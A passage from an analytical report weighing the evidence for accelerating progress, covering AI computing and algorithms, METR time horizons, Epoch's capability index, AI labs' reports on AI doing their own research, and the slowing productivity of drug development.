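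None of these series shows the growth rate rising in 2026. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of 29 October, down from roughly sixfold in the surge of 2023. Some companies are growing faster than the market. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported on 18 November that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. But once a company uses most of the market's chips, Epoch AI argues, its growth depends on how fast the world makes them.

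### Better algorithms and falling prices

Hardware figures leave out improvements in software, which may be as important. A better training method lets a developer reach the same result with less computation. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition had halved every 16 months. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues put the halving time at about eight months in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), with a range of 5 to 14 months, which means a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. With estimates this loose, algorithmic progress could have sped up or slowed down considerably without anyone being able to tell.

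Software also affects how much work a finished model can do on a given chip. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. One year's figure is not enough to tell whether the yearly gain is increasing.

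The price of a fixed AI capability has fallen faster than any hardware price. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), also from Epoch AI, reports that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score required. These are prices per token, the small chunk of text by which developers charge. The cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and newer models often use more because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token falls tenfold but the model uses thirty times as many tokens, the task costs three times as much.

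Both figures can be right, because the more expensive task may be one that no earlier model could do. A fair series would track the lowest cost of completing the same set of tasks at the same success rate. Even then, the steepest price declines tend to come soon after a capability first appears, and extrapolating them over decades would be rash.

### Eighteen times the researchers

According to the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, keeping Moore's law going by doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

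The working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), explains the measure:

research productivity = growth rate of the output ÷ effective number of researchers

For chips, they measure output by transistor density, which they assume grew at a constant 35 percent a year (a doubling every two years). They estimate research effort by dividing the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers by the average pay of male graduates. This gives the number of skilled people that all of this spending, including the part that went to equipment, could have hired. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed about the same, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year.

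If each researcher had remained as productive as in 1971, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold, and chip density would now double about every 40 days. This fits poorly with Kurzweil's law, because investment rose as he expected but only kept the growth rate of chip density steady.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity also fell outside chipmaking, by about 5 percent a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. The Incidental Economist's *Are scientific advances getting harder to achieve?* reports that they also found that US approvals of new kinds of drug stayed roughly constant as the number of researchers grew, and that the lives saved per cancer publication or clinical trial fell nearly eightfold in thirty years. The publication figure probably exaggerates the decline, because scientists may be publishing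 more papers per discovery. For the whole US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The blog Nintil cites a 2020 follow-up that found the same pattern outside the United States.

### Objections to the measure

One objection is that a doubling today is a much bigger achievement than a doubling in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings a chip is some 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds another 32 million times the original density, and *Must-Read* questions why that should take no more people than the first doubling did. Measured by density added per year, the average researcher in 2014 achieved roughly 160,000 times as much as one in 1971.

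Bloom and colleagues partly concede this. They define an idea as a proportional improvement, and they write that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Their measure is debatable for economic growth in general, but it is the right one for the singularity because that claim concerns the percentage rate of growth. Even constant growth at a constant research effort would fall short of what Kurzweil's law requires, and chips did not achieve that.

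Counting the researchers is harder because large electronics firms study many things besides chip density. Estimates of the fall in research productivity range from 8-fold to 352-fold, depending on which spending is counted. The highest estimate is based only on Intel and AMD. It means little, because Intel did just 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so its spending mostly reflects the company's own growth. If early research went unrecorded, the true fall would be smaller. Conversely, useful ideas from other fields would make researchers look more productive than they were.

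Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many researchers produce fewer than twice as many ideas. Bloom and colleagues tried raising the number of researchers to the power of 3/4 to allow for this. On that assumption, an 18-fold rise in researchers counts as about a 9-fold rise in useful effort, which still leaves a large decline in research productivity.

Density is also a narrow measure of output, since chip designers want speed and low power use as well. Nordhaus found that computing performance grew 18 percentage points a year faster than Moore's law implied between 1982 and 2001. Crediting researchers with all of that extra growth at the end of the period and none at the start would raise the growth rate by about half and reduce the 18-fold decline to about 12-fold. The size of the decline therefore depends on how output is measured, but no reasonable adjustment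 eliminates it.

Growth can stay steady for as long as research effort keeps rising, so the decline in research productivity doesn't prove that progress must stop either. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity in chip research may have fallen so steeply because a rapid increase in effort used up the easy ideas sooner.

### Steady growth at a rising price

The fall in the cost of computing has accelerated over 150 years, mostly through a large change in the 1940s and a smaller one in the 1980s. Growth since then is best described as steady, without the shrinking doubling times that Kurzweil's law requires, and it has required increasing effort. Believers in a singularity are right that the growth has been extraordinarily persistent, and predictions of its imminent end have been wrong for decades.

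The current growth in AI computing power depends on rapidly rising spending. If the trends that Pilz and colleagues found continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. By 2035, a single machine would cost about $5 trillion. Spending will have to grow more slowly well before then, unless AI makes the economy much richer. If budgets stayed flat and chips kept improving at recent rates, computing power would still double about every two years, which is fast but much slower than now.

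Bloom and colleagues counted only human researchers, or money that could have hired them, so the historical series cannot rule out a different pattern if AI systems can do the research themselves. Research effort could then grow as fast as computing power, and the effort needed to find each new idea would matter much less.

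## Measurements of AI capability and of AI's share in research

Whether AI could take over from human researchers depends on how fast its abilities are growing and how much of the research it already does. Most of the useful measurements date from 2025 or later, and many come from AI companies reporting on themselves.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most AI tests are scored as a percentage, which cannot show long-run growth because it stops at 100. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with no upper limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. It is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

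METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the successful times to get the length of each task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

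P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should pass 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though it is often taken to mean that the AI works alone for that long. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so a professional who already knew the project might need much less time. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on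 the rest.

| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
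| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | not meaningful |

The first four rows come from METR (2026), a January update that enlarged the set of tasks. With the older set, METR had put GPT-5 at 138 minutes, so changing the tasks raised its score by 55 percent. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the interval for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

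### Doubling times

In the January update, the time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series from 2019, every 131 days among models since 2023, and every 89 days among models since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time of METR's 80 percent horizon at 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimated that the time horizon doubles "roughly every four months".

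Because the three periods overlap, a single rise in the growth rate would produce a sequence similar to 196, 131, 89. The sequence therefore does not by itself show runaway growth, in which doubling times keep shrinking. For example, if the horizon doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every three months from then until late 2025, the average doubling time would be 5.1 months counting from 2019, 3.7 months from 2023 and 3 months from 2024.

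METR also compared how well different curves fit the data for models up to March 2025, and exponential growth fitted much better than hyperbolic, or runaway, growth. This comparison leaves out the most recent models, but it is the closest thing to a direct test of runaway growth on this series.

The rise in the growth rate could be partly an artefact of the scale. The statistician William Fithian reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Leading models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would have made progress in 2024 look faster than it was.

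The easy stretch can't explain the later growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which came out about a year apart, are both beyond it. Going from 60 minutes to 12 hours takes about 3.6 doublings, or one every three and a quarter months. Even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 gives a doubling about every five months, still faster than the long-run average.

Doubling times are also more reliable than the horizons themselves. If METR overestimated the length of every task by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long, but the doubling time would not change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger called ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons, however, could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.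 The doubling time would be affected if METR's best people did the hardest tasks, because those tasks would look shorter than they are.

### The shortage of long tasks

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The old method included a penalty on steep curves, which made the fitted curves slightly too flat (METR, 2026). A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a flatter curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length and exaggerates the horizon. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of earlier models by less. A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month's growth at the 89-day doubling time, so the correction matters little for the trend.

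The lack of long tasks is a bigger problem. METR estimates that 31 of its 228 tasks take a person at least eight hours, but it has measured human times for only five of those 31, and no task is longer than 30 hours. For a model that passes nearly every task, the task length at which it would succeed 50 percent of the time depends on a handful of tasks or is longer than any of them.

Small changes can then have large effects on the estimate, sometimes in the wrong direction. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model did very well on a few public research problems. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.) If the model had passed the tasks under 15 minutes that it occasionally failed, its estimated horizon would have fallen to 9 hours despite the better performance, because the fitted curve could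 then drop more steeply. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, which is why it gives only a lower limit for Mythos Preview's horizon.

Such wide intervals also hide changes of pace. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fifteen months later and was clearly better. If the growth rate rose in, say, the summer of 2026, the change might not be visible in this series for a year or more.

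METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but AI does worse at tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

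### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also gets around the 100 percent ceiling. It combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale for comparing models over time, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains. When models reach the top score on an old benchmark, harder ones can still distinguish between them.

ECI points are an arbitrary unit, so a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80. Comparing the points with time horizons makes them easier to interpret. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points have corresponded to a doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. At that rate, 15 points a year would mean three doublings a year, or one every four months, which agrees with the later estimates of the doubling time.

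In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI calculated that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. A later Epoch AI estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Thirteen months later, GPT-6 Astra leads with 166, as Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is a rise of about 15 points a year.

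Growth therefore accelerated once, in 2024, and then continued at a steady rate. The acceleration is a point in favour of people who expect rapid change, but runaway growth requires a rate that keeps rising. If the rate had risen by another 90 percent in the two years after the break, the ECI would now be gaining about 28 points a year.

Whether steady growth in the ECI means steady progress depends on the scale. Benchmarks are good for ranking models but much less reliable for measuring how far apart they are. If a one-point gain near the top of the scale represents a larger improvement than a one-point gain lower down, progress has accelerated somewhat, and if it represents a smaller improvement, progress has slowed.

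Another measure shows progress speeding up at a different time. In November 2026 OpenAI published how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this score hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then began improving rapidly with GPT-5.3. Most of OpenAI's progress in that flat period must have come from later stages of training, which the score does not cover. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

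### Tests that AI exhausts in months

Progress looks much more dramatic on individual benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent on 3 September. Astra also scored 99.9 percent with software that included OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory, but that score is not comparable with the others.

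FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, then declared it saturated. Between those dates, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so part of the gain may come from better questions.

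A percentage can make steady improvement look like a sudden burst. Treating the ARC-AGI-3 score as a chance of success, which is only roughly right, gives odds (passes per failure) of 0.005 in March, 0.43 in July and 1.7 in September. The odds grew about threefold a month from March to July and slightly less than that from July to September, so improvement was extremely fast but did not accelerate.

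Test makers also choose problems that existing models fail, which gives developers a clear target. A computer can check the answers in both ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, which helps developers as well as examiners. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and receives a reward for each success, so the method works best where a program can recognise success immediately. It is much harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good.

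Progress in one field is an unreliable guide to progress in another, even among the tasks that suit AI. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra has the highest score on the mathematical part of the ECI, 170, but scores 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

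### What AI companies report about their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and no outsider has published a check of them.

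Neither figure measures speed. If AI did 26 percent of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest as before, the work would take 74 percent as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if much of the AI's work is on projects that nobody would otherwise have done.

There is a similar limit on what faster coding can achieve if other work is a strict bottleneck, as Thomas Kwa of METR notes. Suppose a researcher spends half their time coding, and every hour of coding needs an hour of thinking and checking. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could do at most twice as much research. A company can easily produce many times more code without finding good ideas much more often.

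In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours (*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026).

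OpenAI gave more detail two months later. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents' success rate without help doubled between March and October on research tasks that take people two to four hours. Success also varied greatly with the type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models to users. The first two rows of this table are OpenAI's figures. The other two apply METR's formula to them, which gives only a rough estimate:

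| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50 percent success | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Task length at 80 percent success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50 percent horizon for real research work doubled about every five months, close to the pace on benchmarks, while the 80 percent horizon hardly grew. The agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones. The 80 percent result, in the last row, is weaker because it extrapolates to tasks far shorter than two hours. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved.

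Naam reached a more sceptical conclusion from the same data. After adjusting for impossible requests and faulty tools, he put the 80 percent horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The horizons that others had projected from ECI scores were 33 and 41 times as long. Some gap was to be expected, since METR's tasks are self-contained and real work is messy, but one this large is a strong argument against treating benchmark horizons as a measure of what AI can do reliably in a laboratory. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than expected from the benchmark trend. His case is weaker for the 50 percent horizon, where the estimate above shows fast growth.

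Other evidence from OpenAI suggests that people still do the most important thinking. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one said that an agent had suggested important ones. It also reports that progress on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about a sixth faster than the 14 that Epoch AI measured from late 2024. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI nevertheless rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

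Judgment was also the weak point in a small outside test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues took two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol led to much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the models are no longer the newest, but the result agrees with METR's finding that AI-designed evaluations were not useful.

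### Has AI doubled the pace at Anthropic?

Anthropic has committed to a threshold for real acceleration, which Cotra describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Overall progress in capabilities must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

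In September 2026 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document that reports a model's safety tests) reported some acceleration but no sustained doubling of the pace attributable to AI. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5 times the earlier pace. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 later raised this to 1.7, and in early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

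METR published the first outside assessment in the same week. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's version of the ECI, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3.

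METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, mostly to AI assisting people rather than working alone. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

The result is the best evidence so far of a feedback loop, but it is fragile. Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR warned that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. Naam likewise interprets much of the public record as Anthropic catching up to its rivals. He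 also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. This need not contradict METR, because a company can spend more on experiments and staff without speeding up the growth of its training runs.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He accepted that AI was speeding up the research but thought it hard to say by how much. His case for the redactions is reasonable, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgment on the 80 percent figure.

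In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure, estimating that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. It had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in a review published in May (METR 2026), partly for its small sample and the wording of its questions.

A twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubling of the company's rate of progress. Cotra notes that AI improves through both more computing power and better methods. If each used to supply half of the improvement, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computers for experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of better methods with the same computers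 takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten to allow for the easiest ideas running out. Her result is close to what the employees reported, but the assumptions are loose and the polls are poor, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.

The public series do not yet show a second rise like the one METR found at Anthropic, possibly because some models are unreleased. Thezvi concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out. If the whole industry sped up as much as Anthropic appears to have, the best ECI score would rise by about 28 points a year instead of 15, and a year of public releases should be enough to distinguish the two rates.

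## Long series on medicine: new drugs, research costs and life expectancy

Kurzweil treats biology as an information technology, so his argument depends on medicine improving as computing has. But for sixty years, the best-known measure of progress in drug research got worse.

### Eroom's law

In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), the investment analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues compared the number of new drugs approved by the FDA, the US drug regulator, with the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending. They found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called the pattern Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards.

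The number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar of research halved every nine years for sixty years. That is roughly a hundredfold fall, the figure Scannell gives in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. By 2010 an average new drug cost $2.17 billion in research, including spending on failed drugs, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*. In 1950 the same money, adjusted for inflation, would have produced about a hundred drugs.

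Soft Machines also extended the trend to 2329, when a single drug would cost more than the world's economic output, and called this date the "anti-singularity". Soft Machines concedes that this extrapolation is ludicrous, but the method is the same as in extrapolating computer prices to 2045.

The FDA approved 20 to 30 drugs in a typical year until about 2010, so the industry's output did not fall over those decades, but the spending behind each drug grew. Bloom and colleagues' medical results fit the same pattern of rising effort for each advance.

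The cost of developing a drug is hard to estimate. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* compares two estimates. Wouters and colleagues used public accounts for 63 drugs, mostly from small and mid-sized companies, and found a median of $985 million. DiMasi and colleagues used confidential data on 106 products from ten large companies and found an average of about $2.8 billion. These estimates differ about threefold, which is small compared with a hundredfold change, so there is little doubt about the decline itself.

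Counting drugs is nevertheless a crude way to measure medical progress. A covid vaccine that protects billions of people and a cancer drug that adds a few weeks of life each count as one drug. Scannell accepts this and notes that an approval today means something different from an approval in the 1960s. He still relies on the decline because financial measures of research productivity also fell, although much later.

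### Cheap old drugs and poor models

Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes in 2012, which Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, summarises:

- **"Better than the Beatles":** a new drug must compete with a growing catalogue of good old ones, most of them cheap.
- **The "cautious regulator":** each drug scandal since thalidomide has tightened the rules, which rarely loosen again.
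- **"Throw money at it":** companies responded to problems by adding staff and money, because research had paid so well in the past.
- **"Basic research–brute force bias":** researchers overestimated how far molecular biology and the mass screening of compounds would improve a drug's chances in people.

Scannell now gives most weight to competition from old drugs. When a drug's patent expires, its price often falls to around a tenth of what it was, but the drug works just as well. Generics now make up over 90 percent of US prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994. They leave little profit for new treatments in the same field, so companies have moved to diseases that resisted earlier research, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

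Those diseases are also the hardest to study in the laboratory. Tests in animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure predicted well which drugs would help people. Researchers used these tests to find effective drugs, and then had less reason to keep using them. The models for the remaining diseases often lead researchers to choose the wrong drug candidates.

The accuracy of a model matters more than one might expect. Suppose that researchers test many compounds in a model and choose the one with the highest score. If scores and true benefits both follow a bell curve, the expected benefit of the chosen compound is

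expected benefit = ρ × expected top score

where ρ is the correlation between the model's scores and the results in patients. Measured in standard deviations above the average compound, this gives:

| Correlation with patients | Compounds tested | Expected benefit of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 10,000 | 0.77 |
| 0.31 | 100 | 0.78 |

Raising the correlation by 0.11 achieves slightly more than testing a hundred times as many compounds. Scannell broadly agreed with a similar rule of thumb when Lubroth put it to him. By the same arithmetic, a modest decline in model quality could cancel an enormous improvement in testing speed. This explains how laboratory tools could improve so much while drugs per dollar declined, though nobody has measured the correlation for the whole industry over time.

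### The recovery since 2010

The long decline in new drugs per billion dollars of research spending stopped around 2010. Scannell cites Ringel and colleagues (2020), who found a modest rise after that. Approvals roughly doubled, but the average new drug had fewer eligible patients, partly because companies had turned to rare diseases. Many rare diseases have a simple genetic cause, which makes it easier to model them accurately and choose the right patients.

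*The endless frontier* offers a more optimistic account, based on more than 50,000 drug projects between 1990 and 2017. Failure rates had recently fallen at every stage of human testing, and companies were abandoning failing projects sooner. More of the successful drugs also acted in new ways. These are signs of better research, although here too the successful projects tended to serve small groups of patients.

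Sources disagree on whether the recovery has lasted. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, citing Scannell's work, reports that the earlier decline has continued. But Scannell told Lubroth that drugs per billion dollars have been roughly flat since 2010. His own statement seems more reliable. A flat rate after sixty years of decline is an improvement, but it is not yet growth or acceleration.

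Approval counts for the past decade are also flat. According to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), its drug centre approved an average of about 47 new drugs a year from 2016 to 2025. The average was 45.6 in the first five years and 47.4 in the last five. In 2025 it approved 46, half of them for rare diseases.

2026 has been a better year. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 approvals by 9 October, and Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026), an independent tracker, counted 57 by 24 November, the most since the record of 59 in 2018. With a constant average of 47 approvals a year, chance alone would typically move the yearly count by about seven either way, so 57 is not far outside the normal range.

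The timing of approvals also depends on the FDA. BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) describes repeated leadership changes and quotes a consultant who suspects that staff facing layoffs in early 2025 hurried to finish pending decisions. Most drugs approved in 2026 entered human trials years before today's AI existed. A lasting rise to 80 or 100 approvals a year, without a sharp fall in the number of patients each drug helps, would be much stronger evidence than one good year.

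These counts leave out vaccines and gene therapies, which a different FDA centre handles. Adding that centre's decisions raises the 2025 total from 46 to 58. A breakthrough confined to gene therapy could therefore be missing from the usual chart.

### Cheap genomes and expensive trials

DNA sequencing is the best medical example of Kurzweil's exponential progress. *Managing risks in drug discovery* reports that the first human genome took more than ten years and $3 billion to sequence, while by the mid-2010s a genome took a few days and about $1,000. The cost fell fastest between 2007 and 2011, when the US National Human Genome Research Institute's estimate dropped from about $9 million to about $10,000, halving roughly every five months, much faster than Moore's law.

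The same institute's estimates then fell from about $1,200 in late 2015 to about $500 in 2022, halving about every five years. Manufacturers have since advertised genome sequencing for $100, so another rapid fall may have begun. But so far the series looks more like one of Kurzweil's S-curves, with fast progress in the middle and slower progress at the end, than like progress that keeps accelerating.

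Cheap sequencing has helped researchers find the causes of genetic diseases and choose better drug targets. But promising treatments that turn out not to work are still the largest expense in drug development, accounting for about three quarters of costs, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Doubling the share of drugs that succeed in trials from 10 to 20 percent would roughly halve trial spending per approved drug, which would save far more than making sequencing free.

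Trials are large because most treatments have modest effects. Suppose that 10 percent of patients with a disease die within a year and a new drug lowers this to 8 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers need about 3,200 patients in each group. They must then follow those patients for a year, even if a computer designed the drug quickly.

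A very effective drug needs fewer patients to show that it works, but not to show that it is safe. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 33.4 and 25.2 percent of patients in two trials, compared with about 1 percent on placebo. A trial with twenty or thirty patients in each group would probably have detected a difference that large. Takeda nevertheless submitted results from nearly 3,000 patients, some followed for a year.

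Those extra patients are useful because serious side effects can be rare. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 (the usual 95 percent upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of patients). Adding patients doesn't help with harms that take three years to appear. Researchers have to wait for those, or accept the risk and keep monitoring people after approval.

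### Vaccines, CRISPR and one baby

Medicine can advance much faster than average. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and eleven months later British and American regulators authorised the mRNA vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that cells use to make a harmless piece of the virus, so developers could begin designing the vaccine as soon as they had the genome.

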